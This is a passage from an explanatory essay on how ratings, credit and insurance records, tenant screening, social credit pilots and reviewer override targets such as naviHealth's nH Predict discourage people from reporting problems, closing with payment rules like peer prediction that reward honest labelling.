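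The new system reduced retaliation but changed ratings very little. Holtz and Fradkin report in *Tit for Tat?* that the average rating from guests fell by 0.25 per cent, or roughly a hundredth of a star. Written comments changed more. Negative text became 12 per cent more common in reviews by guests and 17 per cent more common in reviews by hosts. One-star ratings fell by 31 per cent, probably because some of them had been revenge. People also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other side had said. The change did not reduce adverse selection, meaning it did not help guests avoid the worse listings.

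Fear of retaliation was well founded on eBay, but it explains little of why Airbnb's ratings are so high. Many dissatisfied Airbnb guests were already willing to give less than five stars. In the 2015 version of the research, only 6 per cent of guests who anonymously said they would not recommend a host had given that host five stars. Hiding reviews also leaves some of the discomfort in place, since hosts later find out who criticised them.

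### When raters are kind

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found another reason for high ratings. They studied a large website where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. The average public rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Ratings also rose on the four other marketplaces for which they had data. Freelancers could not retaliate against a bad rating with one of their own, because the site released both sides' ratings together.

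Better work could explain the rise in ratings, so Filippas and colleagues looked for a second measure of what employers thought. For a time the site also asked employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again, and promised that only the site would see the answer. About 15 per cent said probably or definitely not, but fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public. Of the employers who would definitely not rehire someone, 28.4 per cent publicly gave that person more than four stars. Almost no employers gave a good private answer and a poor public rating. Between June 2014 and early 2015, private scores fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose.

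Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" in written comments gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Filippas and colleagues fitted a model to early comments to predict stars from the text, then applied it to later ones. By 2016 the average rating was 4.86 stars, but the model predicted only 4.25 from the comments. They attribute about two-thirds of the rise in ratings to falling standards, and the true share is larger if the language of the comments also became more generous.

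Their explanation is that employers feel some of the harm they do. Let b be the satisfaction of telling the truth, Δw the future pay a freelancer loses through a bad rating, and c the share of that loss that the employer feels, whether from guilt or from having to deal with an angry freelancer. An employer who received bad work will give it a good rating anyway if

b ≤ cΔw.

Suppose that half of freelancers do satisfactory work 90 per cent of the time, the other half do so 50 per cent of the time, and a satisfactory job is worth 1. If every employer is honest, a freelancer can expect to earn 0.76 on the next job after a good rating and 0.57 after a bad one, so Δw is 0.19. If b is 0.05, any employer who feels more than about a quarter of that loss will lie.

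With only two possible ratings, lying is self-limiting. As more employers lie, a good rating means less, so workers lose less by not having one. The loss falls to 0.13 if no employer is honest. On a five-star scale, standards can fall further. Once almost everyone has five stars, a four can do as much harm as a two once did, so considerate employers stop giving fours too.

In March 2015 the site began showing future employers each freelancer's average private score, updated only after every five new scores so that freelancers could not tell who had given which. This change helps to separate guilt from fear, because employers who feared only an angry freelancer had no reason to change their answers. Private scores nevertheless began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments grew by about 0.13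 points on a ten-point scale and was still widening month by month. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to damage someone's prospects. They acknowledge that freelancers may instead have begun asking for good private scores, or offering to make up for bad work, once those scores counted.

Employers and guests who soften their ratings in this way are protecting the person they rate, not their own scores. A Shipt customer who knows that four stars could cost the shopper a quarter of a Sunday's pay may give five out of decency. Promising the customer anonymity would not make the rating more honest, because the customer's worry is for the shopper.

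### How 4.8 stars can hide worsening service

Imagine a delivery platform that handles 1,000 orders a month. Satisfied customers give five stars. Some dissatisfied customers give one star, and the rest give five because they don't want to get the driver into trouble. If f is the share of deliveries that go wrong and r is the reporting rate, the share of people harmed by a fault who report it, then

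average rating = 5 − 4fr.

| Year | Deliveries that go wrong | Reporting rate | One-star ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 200 | 25% | 50 | 4.80 |
| 3 | 250 | 16% | 40 | 4.84 |

Bad deliveries increase by 150 per cent, yet the average rating rises slightly. Someone watching only the rating would see no change in the second year and an improvement in the third. The rating depends on f multiplied by r, so it can rise either because service improves or because customers give bad deliveries low ratings less often. If the platform responded to the high average by raising its cut-off for deactivation, more customers would have a reason to withhold low ratings.

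### What ratings do well, and whom they disadvantage

Platforms have good reasons to collect ratings. Tadelis points out in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that economic theory predicts markets between strangers will struggle, because buyers cannot see what they are getting before they pay. Holtz and Fradkin add that platforms also use ratings to find people who are struggling and help them improve, and to remove bad actors. Both uses benefit passengers, who may be getting into a stranger's car at night.

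Even generous ratings can be informative in large numbers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, calibrated a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95 per cent likelihood. If one driver gets a few more bad ratings than another over hundreds of trips, the difference may be meaningful even when both averages are close to five. Such comparisons work best when customers rate both people by the same standard at the same time. They do not help an overseer see that the whole service is getting worse while customers' standards fall.

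However, customers do not rate everyone by the same standard. Cunningham-Parmeter cites numerous studies of ordinary service work in which customers rated women and non-white workers lower, after researchers had controlled for objective differences. A study of two gig platforms, TaskRabbit and Fiverr, also found that negative ratings correlated with workers' race and gender. This correlation could partly reflect differences in the jobs people did, but the results from service work make bias a likely cause. Software that averages the stars gives a prejudiced rating the same weight as a fair one, and where averages cluster near the top, a small bias can push a worker below the cut-off.

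Cunningham-Parmeter argues that an employer whose software automatically dismisses workers below a set rating has in effect let customers do the firing, and should be liable when the customers' ratings are discriminatory. He suggests checking low ratings against other evidence and auditing them for patterns. A platform could notice, for example, that one customer had given low ratings to women and high ones to men over dozens of deliveries. He also considers the objection that such checks would make customers less candid. The checks would also need careful design because, by the third year of the delivery example, only 40 customers in 1,000 still give one star. A filter that discarded ratings merely for differing from the rest would remove the last honest reports of bad service.

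## Credit, insurance, rental and government scores

A driver who dislikes Uber's ratings can look for other work, but few people can manage without credit, insurance and housing. Companies in these markets also share their records, so a bad mark from one lender or landlord can follow a person to the next. Three separate questions arise, and their answers often differ: whether complaining can lower a score, whether people think it can, and whether they complain less as a result.

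| What people might hold back | Can it lower a score? | Do people believe it can? | Has anyone measured the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputing a credit report | Not in itself, though side effects are possible | Some do | Not directly, and complaints have soared |
| Filing a small insurance claim | It can raise the premium | Many act as if it does | Yes, by inference from claims |
| Returning faulty goods | Yes, if the person returns things often | Few know of the scores | No |
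| Reporting a landlord | Only if the landlord files for eviction | Tenants mainly fear losing their home | Only for fear of eviction |
| Asking public services for help | In some child-welfare scores | Families mainly fear the agency | Only for people with police or court contact |
| Petitioning officials in China | In some local pilots | Unclear | No |

### Disputing a credit report

An ordinary American credit score is based on payment history, amount of debt, length of credit history, credit mix and new credit, according to FICO's consumer website, myFICO. Payment history and amount of debt make up about two-thirds of a typical score, and complaints are not a factor. The data come from three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Roughly 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and public offices send them records on about 200 million people, according to the *Report to Congress Under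 Section 319* (2015) by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a right to dispute these records:

1. The borrower tells the bureau, or the company that supplied the record, what is wrong.
2. The bureau asks the supplier to check, and normally has 30 days to finish.
3. The bureau corrects what the supplier admits is wrong, updates or deletes what it cannot verify, and keeps the rest.
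4. A borrower who still disagrees can send more evidence, add a statement to the file or complain to a regulator.

The company that may have made the mistake is therefore also the one that checks for it.

*Can Credit Report Disputes Lower Credit Scores?*, by the credit bureau Experian, says that filing a dispute does not in itself affect a score, although a correction can raise or lower it. However, research by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes a code in the credit file that shows that someone is disputing, or has disputed, an account. *Does Disputing Your Credit Report Hurt Your Credit Score*, by the credit monitoring company ScoreSense, says that the scoring firm VantageScore typically leaves out the whole account during a dispute, while FICO leaves out only the disputed information.

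Leaving out a disputed account can hurt a borrower if the account was helping their score. Suppose someone owes $500 on a card with an $8,000 limit and $1,000 on a card with a $2,000 limit. They are using 15 per cent of their available credit. If they dispute a detail on the first card and the scoring model excludes that card, their credit use rises to 50 per cent, which usually lowers a score. An open dispute can also delay a mortgage, because many lenders want disputes settled before they complete the loan.

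In *Disputes can drop your score*, a post on a FICO discussion forum, the user mfinsmi1 blamed a "huge drop" in their credit score on a note that a dispute was in progress. The user was disputing an error that had come back after an earlier dispute, and vowed not to dispute it again. The post is anonymous and cannot establish why the score fell, but borrowers who read it may decide not to risk a dispute.

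In *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports* (2011), a study by the American policy research group PERC, 2,338 people checked 3,876 credit reports and found possible errors in 19 per cent of the reports. The researchers asked participants to dispute the errors and offered extra money to those who hesitated. Most of those who still declined said either that the error was trivial or that reporting it would lower their score.

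Some people who gave the second answer may have feared a penalty for disputing, while others may have found errors in their favour. If a report leaves out a missed payment, for example, correcting it would lower the score. PERC seems to have taken the answer to be about errors of this kind, since it goes on to discuss lenders who give people too much credit because of wrong information. It also groups the two answers together, so we cannot tell from the study how many borrowers feared that disputing itself would count against them.

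The FTC's research suggests that people give up mainly because disputing is tedious. In its 2012 study, 1,001 randomly chosen consumers reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help, and 262 found an error that could affect their credit. The bureaus changed at least one report for 206 people. Scores changed for 129, and 52 moved into a better risk category. A year later, researchers interviewed 121 people whose disputes had left something unchanged. Half of the 84 who still thought their report was wrong planned to give up. They said they were abandoning 40 per cent of these disputes because the error was unimportant or they had lost interest, and another 23 per cent because they lacked the time. Everyone interviewed had already filed a dispute, so the interviews could not include people who were too frightened to start.

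### Millions of complaints

American borrowers as a whole often dispute their credit records. The Senate Commerce Committee found that people contacted Equifax and TransUnion to do so 14.6 million times in 2014 and 27.1 million times in 2016. Experian did not supply its figures. More recent totals cover complaints to the CFPB, which people can make if a dispute fails. The CFPB received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting. Of those that the CFPB passed on to companies, 40 per cent led to a correction or other non-monetary relief.

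Many of the complaints may not come from ordinary borrowers acting alone, so their growth does not prove that people have stopped worrying about their scores. In June 2026 the CFPB blamed the growth on credit-repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools and businesses that dispute accurate records to raise their clients' scores, and concluded that the complaints were not a reliable guide to what consumers were experiencing. An overseer can therefore miss a fault because it receives too many unreliable complaints, as well as because people don't complain.

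Records of earlier disputes are also hard to interpret. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90 per cent of the people who complained about each bureau said they had already tried to settle the matter with it. Between January 2024 and June 2025, Equifax confirmed this for about 37 per cent of complaints and TransUnion for about 30 per cent, while Experian's figure was at least as high as the consumers' figure. Some consumers may have been mistaken, but it is unlikely that nearly all the mistaken ones were complaining about Equifax or TransUnion, so the bureaus probably differ in what they count as a previous dispute.

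The CFPB has since made complaining harder. In February 2026 it began warning people not to complain about a credit report until they had filed a dispute with the credit bureau. NCLC (2026), a consumer law group, objected that people also had to agree to "onerous and legally dubious statements" about their eligibility for help. The CFPB later added stricter identity checks.

In August the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complainants' written accounts, which it called one-sided and unrepresentative. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes using these accounts as a reporter to find wider problems. The CFPB can still read them, but outsiders can no longer use them to check whether it has missed something. If the number of complaints now falls, the new hurdles could be the reason, even if the errors and people's fear have not changed.

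### What credit scores made easier

Citron and Pasquale recount that before credit scoring, shop and bank staff judged for themselves whether a borrower seemed trustworthy. The FTC says shared credit files let lenders make fast and generally reliable decisions, so people can get credit within minutes. In a 2007 report to Congress, the US Federal Reserve concluded that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and more widely available, though it found the evidence limited. Scoring may even protect people who complain, because an old quarrel with a bank manager might influence the manager's instinctive judgment but wouldn't affect a score based on payment records.

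That protection is weaker when lenders score other behaviour. Citron and Pasquale cite a 2008 legal complaint in which the FTC accused the credit card company CompuCredit of treating customers as greater risks if they used their cards to pay for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. A customer who knew of the rule would have a reason to hide a problem or put off getting help, even though paying for these services is not a way of complaining.

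### Insurance claims and returned goods

Insurance offers better evidence that people keep quiet to protect a record. American insurers share claims histories through databases such as CLUE, which is run by the data company LexisNexis and holds up to seven years of home and car claims. Other insurers can check a customer's history before offering a price. Customers who file a claim are reporting that something has gone wrong, though usually not complaining about the insurer, and the claim can make their next policy more expensive.

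Suppose a homeowner has to pay the first $500 of any loss, and expects a claim to add $150 to the premium in each of the next three years. It is worth claiming for a loss L only if

L − 500 > 450,

so the homeowner will pay for any loss below $950. The insurer never hears about a $900 leak, even though the policy covers part of it.

In *Modeling the "Pseudodeductible" in Insurance Claims Decisions*, Braun, Fader and colleagues (2006) used data from the American insurer State Farm to estimate this hidden threshold. Their model separated how often customers had losses, how large the losses were and whether customers chose to claim. Some customers had few losses and claimed for all of them, while others had more losses and claimed selectively. An insurer that counted only claims could mistake the second group for the first. The insurer's data did not include unclaimed losses, so the model estimated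 them from the pattern of claims. The model also could not identify customers' motives, and some may have found a small claim too much trouble.

Insurers may prefer that customers not report small losses, because small claims are expensive to process. European actuaries have long known that drivers pay for minor repairs themselves to keep a no-claims discount, and call this "hunger for bonus". But when customers don't report small leaks, insurers also learn less about which pipes are likely to burst.

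Shops score customers for returning goods. The Retail Equation, an American company, analyses returns for retailers and can advise them to refuse one from a customer whose pattern looks like fraud or abuse. Retailers lose money to people who return stolen or used goods. But a return can also be a report that a product is faulty, and a customer who happens to buy three faulty kettles may look much like someone abusing the policy.

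Few shoppers know enough about these scores to change their behavior out of fear of them. In 2019 the *New York Times* journalist Kashmir Hill obtained her file from Sift, a company that scores customers' trustworthiness for other businesses. The file was more than 400 pages long and included the messages she had sent to Airbnb hosts. A customer who learned this might write more carefully to a host about a broken lock, but no research seems to have tested whether people do this or keep faulty goods to protect a return score.

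### Renting

A landlord may respond to a tenant's complaint about damp by filing for eviction, which creates a court record. Tenant screening companies do not deduct points for the complaint itself, but they collect eviction records and sell reports, and sometimes scores, to other landlords. Federal law generally lets them report an eviction case for seven years. Unless a state seals the record, the filing can appear even if the tenant won or the landlord dropped the case.

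Eviction records are also often unreliable. *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records* (Porton, Gromis and Desmond, 2021) found that on average 22 per cent of the records studied were unclear about how the case had ended or misrepresented the tenant's history. Most American states forbid landlords to evict tenants for complaining, but the tenant may have to prove the motive in court, and by then the eviction filing already exists.

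Complaining can put a tenancy at risk. Citizens Advice, a British charity, estimated in *Touch and Go* (2018) that private renters in England who made a formal complaint had a 46 per cent chance of receiving an eviction notice within six months. At the time, English landlords could evict without giving a reason. Some of these tenants were probably already on bad terms with their landlords, so the complaint may not have caused every notice. Surveys by Shelter, a housing charity, have also found that some renters did not ask for repairs because they feared eviction.

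These tenants feared losing their homes, and the research does not separate this from fear of a bad screening report. Such a report could still make the fear of losing a home worse, because a tenant who expects other landlords to see the filing has more to lose than one who could easily move. In Hirschman's terms, the report penalises voice by making exit harder. Tenants can criticise landlords on review sites, as Citron and Pasquale point out, but a landlord who reports a tenant to a data broker reaches the people who will decide where that tenant can live next.

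### Avoiding institutions that keep records

Some people avoid an institution altogether because they fear where its records might go. Brayne (2014), in *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, tested this with two large surveys of young Americans. The main one covered 15,170 people, about a fifth of whom had been in contact with the criminal justice system, from a police stop to prison. Brayne compared their use of institutions that must keep formal records, such as hospitals, banks and employers, with their involvement in volunteer and religious groups, which don't have to keep them.

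| Outcome | Odds for people with contact, compared with people without | Change in odds when the same people came into contact |
|---|---|---|
| Went without needed medical care | 31% higher | 48% higher |
| Had no bank account | 19% higher | 90% higher |
| Neither worked nor studied | 31% higher | 41% higher (having no job) |
| Did no volunteering | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Did not take part in a religious group | No clear difference | No clear difference |

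Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. About 23 per cent of the whole sample had gone without medical care they needed, and 31 per cent higher odds would raise a 23 per cent chance to about 28 per cent. The first comparison adjusted for background, drug use and past offences, among other things. The second followed people over time, which removes the influence of traits that don't change. It counted only arrest, conviction or prison as contact, and its bank figures come from the smaller survey.

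People with police contact did not volunteer less than others, as they should have if they were simply less inclined to join anything. This makes avoidance more plausible but doesn't prove it. Employers often reject people with criminal records, which could explain why fewer of them had jobs, and losing a job can lead to losing a bank account. Medical care is a better test because Brayne also controlled for health and insurance. Even so, the surveys did not record people's reasons for what they did.

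Fear of records can be well founded. Brayne describes Operation Talon, in which American officials lured people with outstanding warrants to welfare offices by telling them about a bonus or a problem with their benefits. The operation led to more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006. But the fear can also be mistaken. In a study of welfare recipients that Brayne cites, some avoided banks because they thought officials would look at their accounts, even in states that did not ask for recent bank records.

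Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, returned to Brayne's main survey and found that avoidance was not limited to men of colour. They also found, as The Society Pages reports, that people whom the police had stopped were more likely to attend political rallies or contact government officials. Someone may therefore avoid a hospital's records and still complain publicly about the police. All of this research concerns reactions to contact and records, not to scores.

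### Mothers and child protection

Most parents cannot avoid schools and doctors, so they may hold back information instead. Kelley Fong (2019), in *Concealment and Constraint*, interviewed 83 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island, about child protective services, the agency that investigates abuse and neglect and can remove children from their homes. Teachers, doctors and social workers must report suspected abuse or neglect to the agency. The mothers generally kept using schools, doctors and social services but hid hardships, such as problems at home, from staff who might report them, which gave the staff less chance to help.

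This is closer to self-censorship than what Brayne found, because the mothers were still talking to the people who needed the information. Attendance figures would therefore not reveal a problem. Interviews can uncover this motive where a national survey cannot, but interviews with 83 mothers in one city cannot establish how common it is. The mothers also feared a report to the agency rather than a score.

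Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used software to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. It scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that the child will later enter foster care. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that the model drew on records of public benefits and county treatment services. Families who paid privately for the same help left no such records. Parents could therefore have a reason to avoid asking the county for help, even if all the staff wanted them to ask.

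Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops on such tools with 83 people, including families, agency staff and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with the scores largely because they already distrusted the child-welfare system. Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, spoke to 35 people who worked in the system or had been affected by it. These participants worried that risk scores would continue or worsen the system's existing problems, and some suggested alternatives that used little or no technology.

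Neither team measured whether families told services less after an agency introduced a score. The distrust that Brown and colleagues found would also make this hard to measure, because families that already hide their problems from the agency may have little left to withhold. Researchers could compare how often families ask for help before and after a county adopts a score, and over the same period in similar counties that do not adopt one.

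### China's local points schemes

China has no single score for every citizen, although many people outside the country believe it does. The government's 2014 plan for a "social credit system" covered honesty in business, government, the courts and society. At the national level, the system consists mainly of shared records and blacklists. People on the best-known blacklist have failed to obey court judgments, often by not paying a debt, and cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Sesame Credit, which people often mistake for a government score, belongs to a private company.

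The points came from local pilots. *China's Social Credit System* (Rogier Creemers, 2018) describes one in Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, which in 2010 gave adults 1,000 points each and graded them from A to D. Residents lost points for offences such as drunk driving and unpaid loans, and for petitioning in ways that officials considered improper. Tirole calls combining such different behaviours in one score "bundling".

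Chinese people have long been able to petition a higher authority about a grievance, and the central government can learn from petitions about misconduct that local officials would rather hide. But until 2013, higher authorities ranked local governments partly by how many irregular petitions came from their areas, which gave local officials a reason to reduce the number of petitions whether or not they dealt with the grievances. One easy way to do this was to deduct points from petitioners' scores, and another was to harass or detain them.

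Chinese state media attacked the Suining scheme and compared it to the "good citizen" certificates that the Japanese army issued during its wartime occupation. The scheme did not become a national model. In 2019 the central planning agency said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. The following year, central guidelines required officials to have a basis in law or national policy before recording conduct as untrustworthy. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong whose points scheme became famous abroad, later made participation voluntary and focused on rewards. These changes limit the use of scores, but officials still have other ways to stop a petitioner.

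In *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, Genia Kostka (2019) surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users and found that 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, both commercial and governmental. Some may have claimed to approve when they did not, and others may have known little about the penalties. In an experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), support fell among Chinese students who were told that the state could use social credit for repression.

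Approval does not show whether people petitioned less. To find out, researchers would need Suining's petition counts from before and after 2010, and the counts from similar counties that had no points scheme. They would also need a way to tell whether any drop came from people with grievances no longer petitioning or from people having fewer grievances.

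## Scores for the people who check automated decisions

Many organisations have a person check an automated system's decisions, and that person's overrides may be the earliest sign that the system is going wrong. If the organisation grades its checkers on how often they agree with the system, each override lowers the checker's score. Checkers then have a reason to let the system's errors pass, just as petition rankings gave local officials in China a reason to suppress complaints.

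### What a limit on overrides conceals

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 cases a month, the system gets 10 of them wrong, and the reviewer may override no more than 3. Even a reviewer who spots every error can correct only 3, so at least 7 pass. More will pass if the reviewer uses an override on a case the system got right. The monthly record shows 97 per cent agreement, which a manager could easily mistake for 97 per cent accuracy.

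Suppose a reviewer checks n automated decisions, e of which are wrong, and may override at most k. If e is larger than k, at least e − k errors go uncorrected. A reviewer who uses all k overrides agrees with the system in (n − k)/n of cases, regardless of how many errors there were.

| Errors in 100 cases | Overrides used | Errors that pass, at best | Recorded agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 97% |
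| 10 | 3 | 7 | 97% |
| 30 | 3 | 27 | 97% |

A second reviewer with no limit might catch 8 of the 10 errors but also wrongly overrule 2 good decisions. This reviewer's agreement would be only 90 per cent, but 4 decisions would end up wrong instead of 7. A manager who ranked the two reviewers by agreement would therefore rank the better one lower.

The limit also affects how carefully reviewers examine cases. A reviewer with one override left midway through the month has reason to save it for a blatant error, and little reason to study a doubtful case whose result they cannot change.

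Employers have grounds for distrusting overrides. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for job applicants, and found that managers who more often overrode its recommendations ended up with hires who left sooner. They learned this by tracking how long the hires stayed. An employer could likewise grade reviewers on whether their overrides turned out to be right, although that takes longer than counting them.

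### The naviHealth case

The best-known example of such a target comes from American health insurance. In 2020 UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, which managed care after hospital stays for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation. According to the lawsuit described by The Hospitalist, the tool bases this estimate on a comparison of the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of 6 million patients, and also produces a target discharge date.

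The health news outlet STAT investigated the tool in 2023. *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) reports that naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home rehabilitation stays within 3 per cent of the length the algorithm projected, and later narrowed the margin to 1 per cent. The target did not account for differences in patients' health. STAT's own account, in *Denied by AI* (Online Journalism Awards), describes 1 per cent as an overall target and says that employees who did not keep to the predictions faced dismissal.

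The target applies to the total days across all patients rather than to each patient, but it still leaves very little room for longer stays. Suppose a case manager looks after 50 patients whom the tool expects to stay 20 days each, or 1,000 days in all. If five of them each need another week, the total is 35 days over. The case manager would then have to save 5 days under the 3 per cent target, or 25 days under the 1 per cent target, by sending other patients home early.

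naviHealth also had doctors who reviewed cases. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, these doctors deferred to the algorithm, as the Association of Health Care Journalists reports. They may have trusted the tool, or they may have been under pressure themselves, but in either case the employee's objection had no effect. Some employees took their concerns to STAT instead. Their tips led to its final story, about secret rules that kept some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, out of rehabilitation altogether.

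UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was "merely a guide". A naviHealth spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the lawsuit had no merit and that the company did not use the model to make coverage determinations. The last claim could be true in a narrow sense if a person signed every decision, but the reported targets would still pressure that person to follow the estimate.

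The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family disagreed with the decision to stop and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses the insurer of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care.

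An overseer can learn of some bad denials from patients' appeals, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, according to the complaint, which also alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Dividing reversals by denials gives 0.18 per cent, while campaigners divide by appeals and get 90 per cent. Neither figure is the tool's error rate, because nobody has checked the other 9,980 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but very sick patients may be unable to, even with a strong case.

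Potter, a longstanding critic of the insurance industry, also gives figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023 its insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval, patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Because the requests cover many kinds of care, we can't use these figures to determine how accurate nH Predict was, but they show that most appeals can still succeed when many more people appeal.

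The case has moved slowly. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but kept two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories. The documents include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgment, Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports. Such records could show how the company treated staff who disagreed with the tool, which appeal figures cannot.

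In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from suing over prices that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs claim that they overpaid for insurance because nH Predict replaced the review they had been promised. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objected that the company had known of this claim for years. Expert reports were due within weeks, followed by requests to certify the case as a class action. The central allegation was therefore still untested nearly three years after the families sued.

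Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. According to the complaint in a separate case against Cigna, the company's system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Even a doctor who was completely free to disagree could not examine a patient's records in that time.

### Scoring the people who train AI

AI developers also depend on human checkers, usually called labellers. They pay labellers to mark a model's answers or choose the better of two, and train the model to produce answers that people prefer. Rechecking every label would be too expensive, so companies commonly score the labellers, either by mixing in test questions they already have an answer to or by comparing each person's labels with those of other people. Labellers with low scores can lose work.

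Both methods catch people who click at random. Test questions work well when the answer is a plain fact, but less well on matters of judgment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) report that OpenAI selected labellers partly by how closely their judgments matched its researchers', but the labellers it used for training agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

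Suppose five people rate a chatbot's answer about a medicine. Four find it clear and helpful. The fifth, a former nurse, sees that the dose is dangerously high. A score based on majority opinion counts the nurse's label as the mistake. If the nurse expects four out of five others to approve of such answers, approving will produce a match 80 per cent of the time and objecting only 20 per cent. Test questions create the same problem when the person who wrote the official answer missed the error. Labellers usually can't tell which questions are tests, so they have a reason to guess the expected answer every time.

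Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that disagreement often shows an item is ambiguous, and that treating it as a labeller's error discards information. A company could keep the minority labels and ask for reasons, or send disputed items to someone with the relevant training. This costs more than taking the majority view. It is unclear how often labellers hide their disagreement, since their records contain only the answers they chose to give.

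### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Economists have designed payment rules for cases where nobody knows the right answer. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the payer uses one person's report to predict another's and pays the first person according to how accurate the prediction was.

Suppose faults in a chatbot's answers are rare and easy to miss. A second labeller finds a fault in 40 per cent of the answers where the first found one, and in 5 per cent of the answers where the first found none. If labellers are paid only for agreeing, one who finds a fault can expect to earn more by not reporting it, because the second labeller will probably report nothing.

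Peer prediction turns the first labeller's report into a forecast q that the second will report a fault. A report of a fault sets q at 0.4, and a report of no fault sets it at 0.05. The payment, in dollars, is

1 − (x − q)²,

where x is 1 if the second labeller reports a fault and 0 otherwise. If the second labeller is honest, someone who has found a fault can expect

- for reporting it: 1 − [0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4²] = 0.76
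- for hiding it: 1 − [0.4 × 0.95² + 0.6 × 0.05²] = 0.64.

Honesty pays 12 cents more, even though the second labeller will probably disagree. A labeller who has found no fault also earns more by being honest, and can expect 95 cents for reporting none, compared with 83 cents for inventing one.

The weakness is that honesty pays only if others are honest too. If everyone always reports no fault, x is always 0 and each person gets 99.75 cents without reading anything. Honest labellers would average about 94 cents, so a rule meant to draw out criticism can pay best when nobody criticises. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) found that people in an online experiment learned to coordinate on uninformative answers under peer prediction. Most were truthful when the payment did not depend on their peers.

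Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a fix that uses several tasks. It rewards two people for agreeing on the same item but subtracts their rate of agreement on unrelated items, so giving the same answer every time earns nothing. This does not help if everyone follows some other shared cue. For example, reviewers who see an algorithm's recommendation before they answer could all copy it, and their agreement would vary from case to case just as honest agreement does.

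The Bayesian truth serum, introduced by the psychologist Drazen Prelec in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and also rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. In a large group, the second part of the score is

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

using a geometric average. If 20 per cent of reviewers say that a tool is unsafe, and the average prediction was 10 per cent, that answer earns ln 2, or about 0.69. The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the tool is unsafe will then expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and should expect to gain by stating it.

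John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tried the method in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research misconduct. Some learned that a donation to charity would be larger if their answers scored as truthful under the serum. In that group 1.7 per cent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent in the control group. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the method can bring out answers people would rather hide. It needs many respondents who start from similar background beliefs, and in practice most of them have to trust that honest answers are rewarded. Respondents can also still defeat it by agreeing on their answers in advance.

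Both rules also assume that the answer affects only the payment. If a naviHealth case manager risked being fired for departing from the estimate, a 12-cent bonus for candour would not have changed much. An employer would first have to remove the penalty or keep the answers from whoever imposes it.

### When companies measure the use of AI

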